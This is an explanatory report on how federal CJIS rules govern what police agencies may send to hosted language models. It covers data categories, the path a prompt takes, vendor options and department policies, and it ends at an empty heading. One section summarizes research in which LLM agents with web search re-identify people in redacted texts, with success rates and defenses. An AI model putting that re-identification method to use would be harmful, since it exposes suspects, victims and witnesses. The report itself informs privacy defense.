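# Law enforcement data rules and hosted language models: what sensitive agencies may send

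## What the rules protect and what a hosted model does with a prompt

Police and other criminal justice agencies in the United States keep records that federal rules protect, and their staff have started to use language models to work on those records. Language models are programs that draft, summarize and answer questions in ordinary prose. The best-known are hosted models, which an outside company runs on its own computers and users reach over a network. The main rulebook for the records is the CJIS Security Policy, named for Criminal Justice Information Services, the FBI division that runs the national police databases. The policy has no rule on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text and images, so an agency has to work out what the general rules require.

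Suppose an officer is finishing a burglary report. The rough draft includes the suspect's name and date of birth, a stolen car's plate number, and an earlier arrest found in a records check. The officer could paste the whole draft into a free chatbot on a personal phone and ask for a clean version. The department has no contract with the company behind the chatbot and may never learn that the officer used it. Staff use of AI tools that their agency has not authorized is often called shadow AI. In *Shadow AI risks in policing*, Coleman (2026), a Chicago officer with twelve years' service, attributes the practice to paperwork and outdated systems but does not say how many officers do it.

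In a 223-page opinion of November 2025 on the immigration crackdown around Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis noted that an agent had asked ChatGPT for a report narrative after giving it a brief sentence and several images, as Lauer reported in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (2025). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the user as a Border Patrol agent working on a mobile phone. Ellis was concerned about accuracy, while Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at NYU School of Law raised the privacy issue with Lauer. She said that if the agent used the public version of ChatGPT, he probably did not understand that he lost control of the images once he uploaded them. Lauer also paraphrases her as saying that the upload let the images become part of the public domain, which is an overstatement. An upload puts a copy on a company's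 servers under that company's terms, and most users never see the steps that determine what happens to it next.

### Criminal justice information and criminal history

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), version 6.0 of the rulebook, defines criminal justice information (CJI) as the data that the CJIS division provides and that agencies need to do their work. The FBI sorts it into five kinds:

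- biometric data, such as fingerprints and face images
- identity history, meaning a person's record of criminal or civil events
- biographic data about people connected with a particular case
- property data, when it comes with information that identifies someone
- case and incident history

The officer's draft could contain at least three of these. If the details came from a query to an FBI system, the name and date of birth are biographic data, the plate number alongside a name is property data, and the earlier arrest is identity history. It is harder to say how far the rules cover what the officer saw and wrote down at the scene. The rules protect the information until an agency lawfully releases it to the public, for instance through a court, or destroys it under its retention rules.

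The line about the earlier arrest comes under stricter limits because it is criminal history record information (CHRI), a subset of CJI. The legal definition, in *§ 20.3 Definitions* of the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers identifiable descriptions of arrests, detentions and formal charges, and their outcomes, including acquittals. The FBI gives the same protection to ten restricted files in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the database that officers query for wanted people and stolen property. The restricted files include the gang files and the sex offender registry.

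Under the eCFR's *Federal Systems and Exchange of Criminal History Record Information*, an agency may use criminal history record information (CHRI) only for the purpose for which it requested it. A private contractor may receive CHRI only under a specific agreement with the agency, which must include a security addendum that limits use, secures the data and provides for sanctions. The company behind the free chatbot has not signed such an agreement. The FBI may stop exchanging records with an agency that passes them to unauthorized recipients.

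### From the FBI to a local department

The FBI publishes the policy, but police agencies have a large say in it. An Advisory Policy Board recommends changes to the FBI Director, who appoints its members and makes the final decision. According to the FBI's *The CJIS Advisory Process*, regional working groups of state and local agencies nominate members for 20 of the Board's 35 seats, and the Board meets at least twice a year. A police department that wants a change sends a proposal to its state's CJIS officer. The proposal then goes to a working group, often to a subcommittee, and then to the Board and the Director.

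The process is slow. The corrections in version 6.1 came to the Board in its spring 2025 cycle and took effect in June 2026. A rule on generative AI would go through the same stages, so even if the Board took one up today, it might not be binding until well into 2027 or later.

A local department deals mostly with its state's CJIS Systems Agency. Each state has one, which connects local agencies to the FBI's systems and answers for their compliance. In California it is the state Department of Justice. An office of the federal Department of Justice does the same job for that department and for other federal and tribal agencies. The CJIS Systems Agency signs an agreement with the FBI, and each police department then signs one with the CJIS Systems Agency that covers security, logging, training, audits, the sharing of records and other matters. A state may add stricter rules but may not relax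 the FBI's. The FBI (2024) states in a companion document to version 6.0 that the department remains responsible even where a cloud company does the technical work. The document also includes the cloud matrix, a table of which party can carry out each requirement.

Audits follow the same chain. An older version of the policy, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Triennial Compliance Audits*, requires the FBI to audit every CJIS Systems Agency at least once every three years and to review a sample of its local agencies. States audit the other local agencies. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *CJIS IT Security Audits* (2023) states that every agency will be visited every three years, and the Washington State Patrol describes a three-year cycle of business and technical audits.

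The Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Technical Audit 5.9.5 v2.0* (2026), a 68-page questionnaire, requires a department to list every application that processes, transmits or stores CJI, name the outside bodies that support it, and show a signed Security Addendum for each contractor with access. This would identify a hosted model that the department had bought, but would probably miss a chatbot on an officer's phone, because whoever fills in the form can list only what they know about. State audit forms can also lag well behind the rules. This one dates from April 2026, but its title still refers to version 5.9.5 of the policy, which version 6.0 had replaced sixteen months earlier.

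A subcommittee of the Board reviews audit results and recommends escalating sanctions for agencies that fail. As a last resort, an agency can lose access to the FBI's systems, which would leave it unable to run its own checks for warrants or stolen cars. Improper sharing of criminal history can also bring state or federal criminal penalties.

### Versions 6.0 and 6.1, and the zero-cycle

Version 6.0, of December 27, 2024, completed a long rewrite. As Police Chief Magazine's *CJIS Security Policy Modernization* explains, the aim was to bring the policy into line with a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes and federal agencies already use. That added many requirements at once, and the FBI phased in the penalties. It sorted the requirements into four priority levels and set these terms:

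- Requirements that already existed in version 5.9 carry penalties now, whatever their priority level.
- New requirements at Priority 1 carry penalties as soon as the FBI publishes them.
- New requirements at Priorities 2 to 4 are zero-cycle requirements, which auditors check but do not yet penalize. The zero-cycle runs from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2027.

An agency therefore cannot treat every Priority 2 requirement as optional for now. The duty to have a written agreement before exchanging CJI with another system is Priority 2, but it predates the rewrite, so an agency can already face penalties for violating it. The requirement on external system services, which bears directly on buying a hosted model, is also Priority 2, but it is new and falls in the zero-cycle, which has about ten months left. Continuous monitoring of systems is Priority 1 and has carried penalties since version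 6.0 came out. The FBI began auditing against version 6.0 on October 1, 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2025-ISRS-001* (2025).

Version 6.1 followed in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026), sent to the state's police agencies four weeks later, lists the changes, which are mostly fixes. The minimum key length for encrypting CJI in transit rises from 128 to 256 bits. Agencies must check for missing security updates monthly instead of quarterly. They must also report a suspected security incident up the chain immediately, without waiting to confirm it. None of the listed changes moves the 2027 date or concerns AI.

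For *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026), a retired public safety lieutenant who writes a newsletter on AI in policing, searched the text of version 6.1 for AI rules. He found "artificial intelligence" once, in a passage on detecting malware, and nothing on generative AI or chatbots. He also looked for guidance on unapproved use from state attorneys general, state CJIS offices and fusion centers (the state hubs where police share intelligence), but found none. State IT offices in three states have told employees to keep sensitive data out of public AI tools, but they wrote that guidance for state agencies in general. Two state police forces have orders that bind only their own staff.

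Anyone can repeat a word search of a public document and confirm which words it contains. Failing to find state guidance is weaker evidence, because state offices do not publish everything they tell agencies. The Texas Department of Public Safety, for example, runs an email list and a monthly call on CJIS security, and could easily have answered a question about chatbots through either one. Its public news page discusses AI only as a tool for phishing and impersonation.

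Chatbots are not exempt just because the policy has no rule specific to them. The FBI wrote the policy to be "architecture independent", meaning that an agency can swap one technology for another while the required protections stay the same, so criminal justice information (CJI) is still protected when it appears in a prompt. The general wording does not settle how requirements that the FBI framed around databases, networks and cloud storage apply to a service that processes a prompt, generates more text from it, and may keep both.

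### The path of a prompt

A prompt is everything sent to the model in one request. For the officer this means the pasted draft and usually also any attached photographs or files, the earlier messages in the conversation, and instructions that the company adds out of the user's sight. Language models do not remember earlier requests, so the service sends the earlier conversation again each time. If the officer pastes the draft and then asks for three changes, one at a time, the model processes the suspect's name at least four times.

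An officer's phone holds copies of a prompt before it is sent. The draft sits on the clipboard and may also be in the app's local history or in an automatic backup to the officer's personal cloud account. The agency can control these copies on a department computer but generally not on a personal phone, where anyone who can unlock the phone can read them.

**The network.** The phone encrypts the prompt before sending it, so the mobile carrier can see which service the officer is contacting but not what the officer wrote. Some agencies route their web traffic through a gateway that decrypts and inspects it. This can leave the agency with a copy of the prompt, and it lets the agency block the request. A phone on a mobile connection bypasses the gateway.

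The provider's front-end servers decrypt the prompt, check the account, and assemble the full request. Encryption in transit protects the prompt only until this point. The servers log the account, time and size of the request, and some services also log the text. Engineers who investigate faults may be able to read those logs. If the officer is using a report-writing product from a police software firm, that firm may pass the prompt on to another company's model, in which case both companies decrypt the prompt and log the request.

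**The model.** The service turns the text into numbers and runs them through the model on specialized processors. Ordinarily the text has to be readable in the machine's memory during this step. Nobody normally looks at it there, but staff with deep access to the machines might in principle be able to, and some providers use hardware that isolates the memory to make this harder. The service may hold intermediate results for a while to answer similar requests faster. Answering does not change the model, so the chatbot does not learn a suspect's name during this step and repeat it to the next user. However, if the model can search the web, it may put details from the prompt into a search query and so send them to another company.

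**Abuse monitoring.** Providers store and review prompts and outputs to detect misuse. Software flags suspicious material, which employees or contractors may then read. This is when someone outside the agency is most likely to read the officer's draft. Police work may well be flagged more often than office work, because reports on drug sales, threats or sexual assaults contain many of the words and images that these filters look for.

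**Storage.** A chat service normally keeps a conversation in the user's history until the user deletes it. Copies in logs and backups can last longer, depending on the provider's retention schedule, and a legal demand can require the provider to keep them or hand them over. Support staff may open a conversation when a user reports a problem.

**Training.** Some providers use stored conversations to train later models, and people may read and rate samples in the process. A model can also memorize and reproduce passages of its training data, so training is the only step through which an officer's text could eventually reach another customer. Coleman writes that public platforms store what users type in order to improve their models. This is a sound warning to officers but too broad as a description, because the practice depends on the company, the type of account and often a setting that the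 user can change, which a department cannot check on an account it does not know exists.

### Four ways of getting a model

How much of this path applies depends on how the agency gets the model. The same model may be available in several ways, so an agency can learn very little from its name about where the data goes.

| Way of getting the model | Whose terms cover the data | Who runs the computers | Where outsiders may hold or read a copy |
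| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer service | The company's standard terms for individuals | The AI company | History, logs, abuse review, and often training |
| Enterprise service | A contract with the agency or its software vendor | The AI company or a cloud provider | Logs and abuse review, as far as the contract allows; usually no training |
| Government cloud | A contract for public bodies | A provider, in a separate environment | As for an enterprise service, usually with fewer people who have access |
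| Self-hosted model | The license for the model | The agency | Nowhere, unless a contractor maintains the system or it calls outside services |

The officer's free chatbot is in the top row. In the two middle rows, the department can hold the provider to its promises, which matters because the department cannot monitor the provider's servers itself. For example, a provider can agree to zero data retention, which means it stores neither prompts nor outputs after answering. Government clouds are commonly authorized under FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use.

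A self-hosted model is one the agency runs on computers it controls, using downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No model company receives the prompt, so most of the copies outside the agency disappear. The agency is then responsible for protecting the logs and stored conversations itself, and it may have a small IT staff or share one with the city.

There are several views on whether the law enforcement rules should decide what agencies with sensitive records may send to a hosted model, and whether they suit that purpose. One is that the rules should apply as they stand, because a hosted model is one more outside service and the FBI wrote the policy to outlast particular technologies. Another is that they should remain the base, with added terms for what general security rules may handle badly, such as training on prompts, retention for abuse monitoring, and records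 of what staff asked the model. A third is that agencies should rely mainly on another framework, such as FedRAMP, privacy law or new AI legislation, and leave the CJIS rules to govern the FBI's own data. The most cautious is that agencies should keep protected information away from outside companies' models entirely, by running a model in-house, removing identifying details before anything leaves the agency, or not using a model.

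## Deciding which information the rules cover

Before an agency chooses a service, it has to decide which facts its staff may put into a prompt. The CJIS Security Policy covers only some of a police department's records, and not always the most sensitive ones. The policy defines criminal justice information (CJI) by whether an FBI system provided it, so it protects an entry for a stolen car once the entry appears with someone's name, but it may not cover a rape victim's statement to a detective.

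### Where a fact came from

Whether the policy covers a fact can depend on how the officer learned it. Suppose an officer writing a burglary report knows about the suspect's earlier arrest. If he read about it in a response from the Interstate Identification Index, the national index of criminal histories, it is criminal history record information (CHRI) and has the strictest protection. If he made that arrest himself or heard about it from the suspect's sister, the policy does not cover it. Similarly, a Wilmington Police Department directive counts a driver's history as computerized criminal history if it arrives through DCI, a criminal information network, but does not count license and registration details.

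The FBI's definition and its exceptions give an agency four questions to ask about each fact:

1. Did it come from an FBI CJIS system, directly or through a state network? If not, the policy does not cover it, though state law or the agency's own rules may.
2. Has an agency lawfully released it to the public? If so, the protection has ended. For a record that came up in court, the protection ends only if the public could get that record through a records request.
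3. Is it only a transaction control number, such as the code for an agency or a database entry? These are exempt as long as nothing sent with them reveals CJI or identifies a person.
4. If it is still CJI, is it criminal history, or does it come from one of the restricted files?

None of the four depends on how much harm disclosure would do. The definition also looks stable for now, since the California Department of Justice lists no changes to it in version 6.1.

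### Purpose limits on criminal history and restricted files

An agency may use criminal history only for the purpose of its request, and this limit also applies when staff put the history in a prompt. The FBI requires users to give a reason for a query whenever a state or database manager asks for one. An officer who checked a suspect's record while investigating a burglary can use it in the report on that burglary, and having a properly contracted model help with the wording arguably stays within that purpose. Pasting the record into a chatbot to try out a new product falls outside it, as does a provider's use of the record to fix its own software.

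The recipient matters as much as the reason for sharing. Criminal justice agencies may receive these records for criminal justice work, which under the eCFR includes screening job applicants. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Security Listserv* (2025) told agencies that fire and ambulance crews do not get unrestricted access to CJI because the policy reserves it for bodies involved in the administration of justice. A paramedic who treats a suspect at the scene has no general right to see what is on the officer's terminal, so a software engineer at an AI company certainly needs a specific legal basis.

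Agencies may share the restricted files in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) only for law enforcement. They may use the other NCIC files, such as those on wanted people, for any authorized purpose that fits their responsibilities. They may also pass information from these other files to other government bodies, or to private bodies legally allowed to have it, but they may not share it commercially.

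The FBI illustrates the difference between restricted and unrestricted files with an invented case. A resident of Springfield asks the police whether his new neighbor has an outstanding warrant. The department's query returns a warrant from an unrestricted file and an entry from the restricted Threat Screening Center file. The department tells him about the warrant but not the other entry. An officer using a chatbot could easily send it the restricted entry, because both entries arrive in one coded response and the quickest way to have a model explain the response is to paste in the whole thing.

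### Retyped, summarized and inferred facts

Retyping a record does not change its status. FBI policy requires protection for criminal justice information (CJI) "regardless of its form, use, or method of dissemination", which covers a record that an officer copies by hand into a chat window. The policy also exempts an officer who reads CJI aloud over a cell phone from its encryption and authentication requirements. That exemption would be unnecessary if CJI lost its status when spoken.

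A summary can also disclose a record. The California Department of Justice's *Updated Guidance on Agencies Authorized to Obtain Information* (2025) restricts both records from CLETS, the state's police network, and information "derived from" them. Local civilian oversight boards need a subpoena or court order to get derived information. The bulletin warns that the FBI could cut off every California police agency's access to federal records if agencies break the federal rules. An Indiana rule, *Dissemination of Data via IDACS NCIC*, goes further and forbids anyone to tell a person with no right to receive CJI whether it exists, so even saying "his record came back clean" to that person is a disclosure.

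Inferences are harder to classify, and the policy has no threshold for them. "He is likely to run" might be based on a warrant the officer found in NCIC, or on the suspect having climbed out of a window. A workable test is whether the sentence reveals anything about the FBI record that the rest of the prompt does not. The test applies to a model's output too. If the prompt contains a criminal history, a summary of it contains the same protected facts. If a model guesses from a witness's account that the suspect has been in prison, the guess is not CJI, because no FBI system provided it, though it could still do the suspect a lot of harm.

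### A ten-line arrest report

Here is an invented report, with each line sorted by where the officer got it.

| Line of the report | Where it came from | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. At 2:10 a.m. on March 3 I answered an alarm at the feed store. | Dispatch call, also in the public daily log | Public |
| 2. I arrested Carl Voss, 34, for burglary. | The officer's own act, also in the public daily log | Public |
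| 3. Voss told me he was living at his mother's address. | The suspect | Personal data outside the policy |
| 4. His license showed a different address. | State driver records, through the police terminal | Personal data outside the policy on a narrow reading; state network rules may apply |
| 5. He has a warrant in the next county. | NCIC, unrestricted file | CJI |
| 6. He is listed as a gang member. | NCIC, restricted file | CJI, protected as criminal history |
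| 7. He was arrested for burglary in 2019 and the charge was dropped. | Interstate Identification Index | CJI, criminal history |
| 8. The pickup behind the store was stolen on Sunday. | NCIC vehicle file | CJI, because the report names a person with it |
| 9. Ana Ruiz, who lives opposite, saw him break the window and is afraid of him. | Witness interview | Personal data outside the policy |
| 10. Given his past, I think he will do it again. | The officer's inference from line 7 | CJI on the better reading |

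Line 2 is public only because this department publishes a daily log. Arrests are part of a person's criminal history, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) exempts wanted posters and police blotters, the chronological logs that law or long custom makes public, from its rules for state and local criminal history records. If the department kept no public log, line 2 would move to the middle category because it would be the officer's own knowledge of a named person.

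The policy protects the information in line 8, which the pickup's owner has probably already told many people in town, but not the information in line 9. Line 9 would do the most damage if it got out, because Ruiz is frightened and lives across the street from the crime.

The sorting works here because the table lists the source of each fact, which a finished report does not. Once the officer has merged ten lines into two paragraphs, a colleague who later copies the text into a prompt cannot tell that the 2019 arrest came from an FBI query. An agency can ask officers to mark such facts as they write, or it can treat the entire text of any report that followed a records check as CJI. The second rule is easier to follow but will also block many harmless uses.

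### Where reasonable readers disagree

The biggest dispute is over whether the rules cover the department's own records system. A vendor's answer in Police Magazine's *To what types of data does the FBI-CJIS Security Policy apply?* treats data in a records system as clearly CJI. But the definition of CJI begins with data the FBI "provided", and on that wording a burglary report that an officer typed from his own observations is not CJI. Other FBI wording gives the broader view some support. The FBI describes its five categories of CJI as the data sets its systems house, and these include case and incident history, which comes partly from local reports. It also writes of protecting CJI from its creation onwards, and local agencies create much of it.

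The narrow reading fits the definition better. It also fits the FBI's role, since the policy is a condition of using the FBI's systems, which do not include an officer's notebook. But an auditor who takes the broader view will look unfavorably on a department that relied on the narrow one without asking. The department should get a written answer from the state's CJIS Systems Agency before allowing any use that depends on it.

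License plate readers raise a smaller version of the problem. The same vendor says it is generally accepted that a plate detection is not CJI, because it is anonymous. That seems right for a bare list of plates, times and places, but it stops being right when the system matches a plate to an NCIC entry and someone adds the owner's name.

A third disagreement is over names and addresses taken from an FBI record. The FBI lets agencies extract personal information from CJI for official business only and tells them to write their own policies for handling it, based on state and local privacy rules. The full policy adds that it sets no auditing, logging or staff screening requirements for personal information as such. It makes more sense to limit this lighter treatment to details that no longer reveal anything about a criminal record, such as a mailing address in a letter about returned property.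 Someone could also read it as permission to take a suspect's name and date of birth from an NCIC response and send them anywhere the local privacy rules allow, but that would remove much of what the definition of CJI covers, since biographic data is itself a category of CJI.

### Whether redaction is a way out

An officer could remove names before sending the text, but whether the policy still covers it depends on the category of information. A description of a stolen pickup with no name attached is not covered, at least if the plate is removed too. Criminal history consists of identifiable descriptions, so it stops being covered only if nobody can work out who the person is. The definition of case and incident history has no such condition, and the FBI has not clearly endorsed the position that a redacted report is free of CJI. The policy does list de-identification among its requirements,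 at the lowest priority level.

The FBI's definition of personal information includes anything "linkable to a specific individual", so in practice, whether the rules cover a redacted text depends on how easily someone could link it to a person. Language models with web search have made such linking much easier. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used ordinary commercial models to link 6 of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific published work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka, Swanson et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate system that extracts identifying details from a text, searches for candidates and reasons about the best matches. It identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection of interviews.

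Neither study had a list of right answers for those interviews, so *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) uses a test with known answers. It starts with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers removed people's names and anything else that pointed directly to the subject, then asked models to identify each subject using up to ten web searches, with results from the Reddit forum blocked. The five strongest of fifteen setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models with downloadable weights, relying only on their training and no search, did so in 15% to 28%.

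Wen and Li then tested defenses on 143 interviews. Standard software that masks names, places and organizations changed only 0.42% of the characters, and Kimi K3, the strongest model in this test, still identified 85.3% of the subjects, down from 97.2%. The software looks for names, while most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a period of time. These are the average results across twelve setups:

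| Defense | Subjects correctly identified, on average |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and organizations | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing the phrases that past attacks had relied on | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The last row gives an agency the weakest protection, because anyone who wants a name can leave the instruction out. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it in its searches. False details are no use in a police report, because they could end up in front of a judge. Removing the identifying phrases is the most promising of these methods for police work. The model that picked them out was small enough for an agency to run on its own computers, so the agency would not have to send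 out the unredacted text. But removing the phrases still left about a third of subjects identifiable on average, and in a police report those phrases are often the evidence.

These percentages do not carry over directly to police reports. Everyone in the test had put themselves on the web, and at least one model had already solved each of the 143 interviews in the defense test. When Wen and Li searched the whole collection of 1,250 real interviews, they found 43 verifiable matches, or 3.4%. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus tested language models on Swiss court rulings in 2024. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) summarizes their finding as a low risk for well-anonymized cases, with a possible threat in future, but models have improved a great deal since the test.

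In *AgentDoxx*, the models picked the right person 91.2% of the time once the subject's name appeared anywhere in the search results. So for a police department, the main question about a redacted report is whether a public page connects its details to a name.

A web search can usually identify the people involved in a rare crime in a small town, even after their names are removed from the police report. Suppose someone poisons a neighbor's horses in a county of 4,000 people, and an officer removes every name and address from the report before asking a chatbot to tidy it. The local paper will have covered the arrest, so a search for the crime and the county brings up the suspect and probably the owner of the horses, who is a victim. Removing the county helps only a little, since few people poison horses in any given year. A shoplifting report from Houston with the names and the store removed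 is much safer, because hundreds of cases would fit it.

When the right name was in the search results but a model didn't choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time, and in a small town that person could be the suspect's brother.

Redaction is a sensible precaution for text that an agency already has permission to send, but a poor reason to send text that would otherwise be prohibited. An agency that allows such text to be sent after redaction should judge each report by how unusual the events are and how small the place is.

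### How three police forces draw the line

Police forces that have written rules on AI mostly avoid asking officers to sort a report line by line. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a March bulletin from the Montgomery County Police in Maryland, based its limits on computer systems instead. It advised staff not to give chatbots information directly from dispatch, the records system, a regional database called LinX or any other police software. This is easy to apply because officers know which system they are using, and it covers locally written reports without anyone having to decide whether they are CJI. But the bulletin was advice on best practice, and the word "directly" leaves room for an officer to retell the same facts from memory. It also warned against pasting text from government websites, which covers material that is already public.

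Illinois State Police Directive SRV-230 restricts the use of public AI tools by type of data. Staff may not enter CJI, data from state networks or personal information. This closes two of the gaps in the arrest report by covering the state driver record in line 4 and the witness in line 9. The officer must still decide whether a redacted narrative contains personal information, and in the horse case it does.

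The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions*, an order dated June 11, 2026, has the broadest rule. Members may not upload any official information to an AI program, including Microsoft's Copilot, unless a department order, policy, procedure or training bulletin explicitly allows it. Approval by the City of San Diego is not enough. The department does not currently authorize generative AI for writing police reports, search warrants or other official documents. The one exception is for technologies with AI components that the city has approved under its surveillance ordinance.

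San Diego's rule is the easiest of the three to follow on a night shift because it treats every line of an arrest report the same way. It also leaves the decision to people who can read a contract, which patrol officers can't be expected to do. However, it bars officers from asking a chatbot to shorten a press release that is already on the department's website. San Diego and Montgomery County both defend their rules partly with the sweeping claim that models absorb what users type, but the rules make sense without it.

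Another weakness of a blanket ban is that officers with a backlog of reports may ignore it. A department that approves nothing gives its staff a reason to use their own phones. San Diego's order at least sets out how approval would work.

### Sensitive data outside the policy

Agencies outside policing can hold records at least as sensitive as anything in NCIC. A child protection file may contain allegations of abuse, medical details and the address of a foster home. If the caseworker gathered all of this from interviews, schools and doctors, none of it is CJI, so the policy doesn't cover it. A foster parent's background check in the same file might be CJI, because the definition includes data the FBI provides to civil agencies for their own work.

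Inside a police department, the CJIS rules on contracts, screening and encryption also do not apply to witness statements, informants' tips, victim interviews or the notes of an officer who never ran a records check, unless the agency decides to apply them. Other laws may protect some of this material.

Some public bodies have set their own rules. The Texas Juvenile Justice Department's *Generative AI Usage* (2026), in force since March 9, bans unapproved generative AI for everyone who uses the department's systems or data, regardless of where a record came from. Oregon's rule depends on how sensitive the data is. *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (Woods, 2025), issued by the state's chief information officer, tells state agencies to use generative AI tools, including Copilot, within the state's existing data classification policies.

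Oregon's approach suits a child protection agency better than the FBI's definition does, because it grades information by what disclosure would do to people. Police, though, would have to grade thousands of documents and still give CJI the protections the FBI requires, whatever grade they assigned it. A police department can combine the two by applying the CJIS rules to anything that came from an FBI system and putting witness, victim and informant material in the same protected class by local order. The FBI's policy allows stricter local rules. The department then needs only one standard when it buys a service, and Ana Ruiz's statement gets the same protection as the record of the stolen pickup.

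## Choosing a service and dividing responsibility for its security

After deciding which records to protect, a department has to find a service that is allowed to receive them. A consumer service lacks the contract that criminal justice information (CJI) requires, but it is fine for light edits to a press release that is already public.

Enterprise services usually get new features first, and some cost very little. OpenAI is offering ChatGPT to federal, state, local and tribal governments with no license fee, instead of the standard $15 per user per month. Government clouds restrict who can work on the machines, which matters a great deal for CJI, but they often lack features. Claude for Government has no web or mobile access, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, so an officer could use it on a department laptop but not on a phone. A self-hosted model leaves all the security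 work to the department.

A government cloud is the best default for CJI in most departments. A department with two IT staff can't realistically secure its own model server, and an ordinary enterprise contract often leaves unclear whether the provider's engineers have passed the background checks the police rules require.

### What the companies offer for CJI

Google has the most explicit offer. Google Cloud's *Data Boundary for Criminal Justice Information Systems (CJIS)* describes a folder for all of a department's work on CJI. Google limits the folder to US data centers, sends support cases to background-checked staff in the US, and requires customers to encrypt stored data with keys they manage. The products it supports there include Generative AI on Vertex AI, its service for building software on language models, and Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. The package is part of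 a tier that adds 20% to the bill.

Vertex AI also offers other companies' models, including Claude. Google lists no restrictions on its generative AI service in the CJIS folder, but a department should still get written confirmation that the model it wants is covered. It should also ask about Gemini for Government, because Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* requires a folder set up for FedRAMP High or a Defense Department security level, and the CJIS folder is a separate setup.

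Microsoft offers two versions of its Azure cloud. In Azure Government, staff who might see CJI have passed fingerprint checks, and Microsoft signs agreements with the states. Azure Commercial staff have not passed these checks, so the department has to hold the encryption keys itself. Microsoft's February 2026 post *Azure Government or Azure Commercial for CJIS 6.0* describes the government version as simpler to make compliant. An older Microsoft page, *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS)*, lists five states that had no agreement with the company: Delaware, Louisiana, Ohio, South Dakota and Wyoming. The agreements cover only named services, so a department has to check that they include the model it wants.

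OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software send requests to a model, had reached FedRAMP Moderate. Its models are also available at FedRAMP High in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work. OpenAI's table of compliance levels does not list CJIS.

OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Gov, which it describes as self-hosted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the department installs only the chat application, in its own Azure account. The model itself runs on a Microsoft service, so it counts as hosted under the rules, and the department needs to put its questions to Microsoft. At launch, OpenAI said this setup made it easier for agencies to manage requirements such as CJIS.

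Anthropic names three routes that agencies with CJI typically use: Claude for Government, Claude through Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's model service) in AWS GovCloud, and Claude through Vertex AI with Google's compliance controls. In each case the agency's security team must have approved the environment.

| Route | FedRAMP level | Position on CJI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and OpenAI API for FedRAMP | Moderate | No CJIS entry in OpenAI's table |
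| OpenAI models in AWS GovCloud | High | No CJIS entry in OpenAI's table |
| ChatGPT Gov | Depends on the agency's Azure setup | OpenAI says it makes CJIS easier to manage |
| Claude for Government | High | Anthropic names it for CJI |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock, AWS GovCloud | High | Anthropic names it for CJI |
| Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's own API | None yet | Anthropic points agencies with CJI elsewhere |
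| Generative AI on Vertex AI | High | On Google's list of CJIS products |
| Azure Government | High | Fingerprint-checked staff, agreements with most states |

The free license is tempting for a small department, but OpenAI does not list a CJIS status for the product that comes with it.

### No one certifies a product as compliant

The FBI does not certify cloud services against the CJIS Security Policy, as Microsoft acknowledges on its older page. States review providers but mostly avoid vouching for them. In the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Cloud Guidance*, the state agrees to vet Microsoft's staff but says it does not certify Microsoft's cloud as compliant and leaves that decision to each agency. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's network security policy of August 2025 describes its vendor screening as a check that a company agrees to meet the rules and can do so. Each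 department is responsible for setting up the product correctly.

Texas comes closest to an approval. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *SaaS Assessment Process* (2024) requires an agency to receive a formal Notice of Compliance before a cloud product handles CJI. The notice covers the setup that the agency proposed, so another department can't simply rely on it.

Companies also hire their own assessors. Google's *Announcing AI service expansion and CJIS 6.0 readiness for public safety* (Ravulur and DeRusha, 2025) reports that the assessment firm Coalfire validated Google's cloud against version 6.0. It also reports that Google has passed every state review so far, but doesn't give the number of reviews. A department that hears "CJIS compliant" from a salesperson should ask who did the review, which version of the policy they used, and whether the review included the language model.

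FedRAMP and the CJIS policy are different sets of rules, but both draw on the same federal catalogue of security controls. A FedRAMP audit is therefore good evidence about matters such as network defenses and software updates, but even FedRAMP High authorization doesn't cover everything the CJIS policy requires. For example, Azure Commercial and Azure Government both hold FedRAMP High authorization, yet only Azure Government's operations staff go through the fingerprint checks for CJI.

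Minnesota requires a cloud that stores CJI to have FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization, to have the equivalent from GovRAMP (a similar program for state and local government) with added CJIS controls, or to have passed the state's own screening. The cloud must also be in the US, its territories, tribal lands or Canada, and any of the provider's staff who can access unencrypted CJI must live and work in those places. Texas DPS tells agencies that version 6.1 expanded the guidance on FedRAMP clouds, but California's itemized list of the changes does not include this one. Until a state office confirms the change, departments should not assume that FedRAMP authorization counts for more than it did before.

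FedRAMP authorizes cloud services, and Anthropic points out that a model is a software component, so Claude has no FedRAMP status of its own. The model runs in an authorized environment when a department uses it through AWS GovCloud, but not when the department uses Anthropic's own API.

### The cloud matrix

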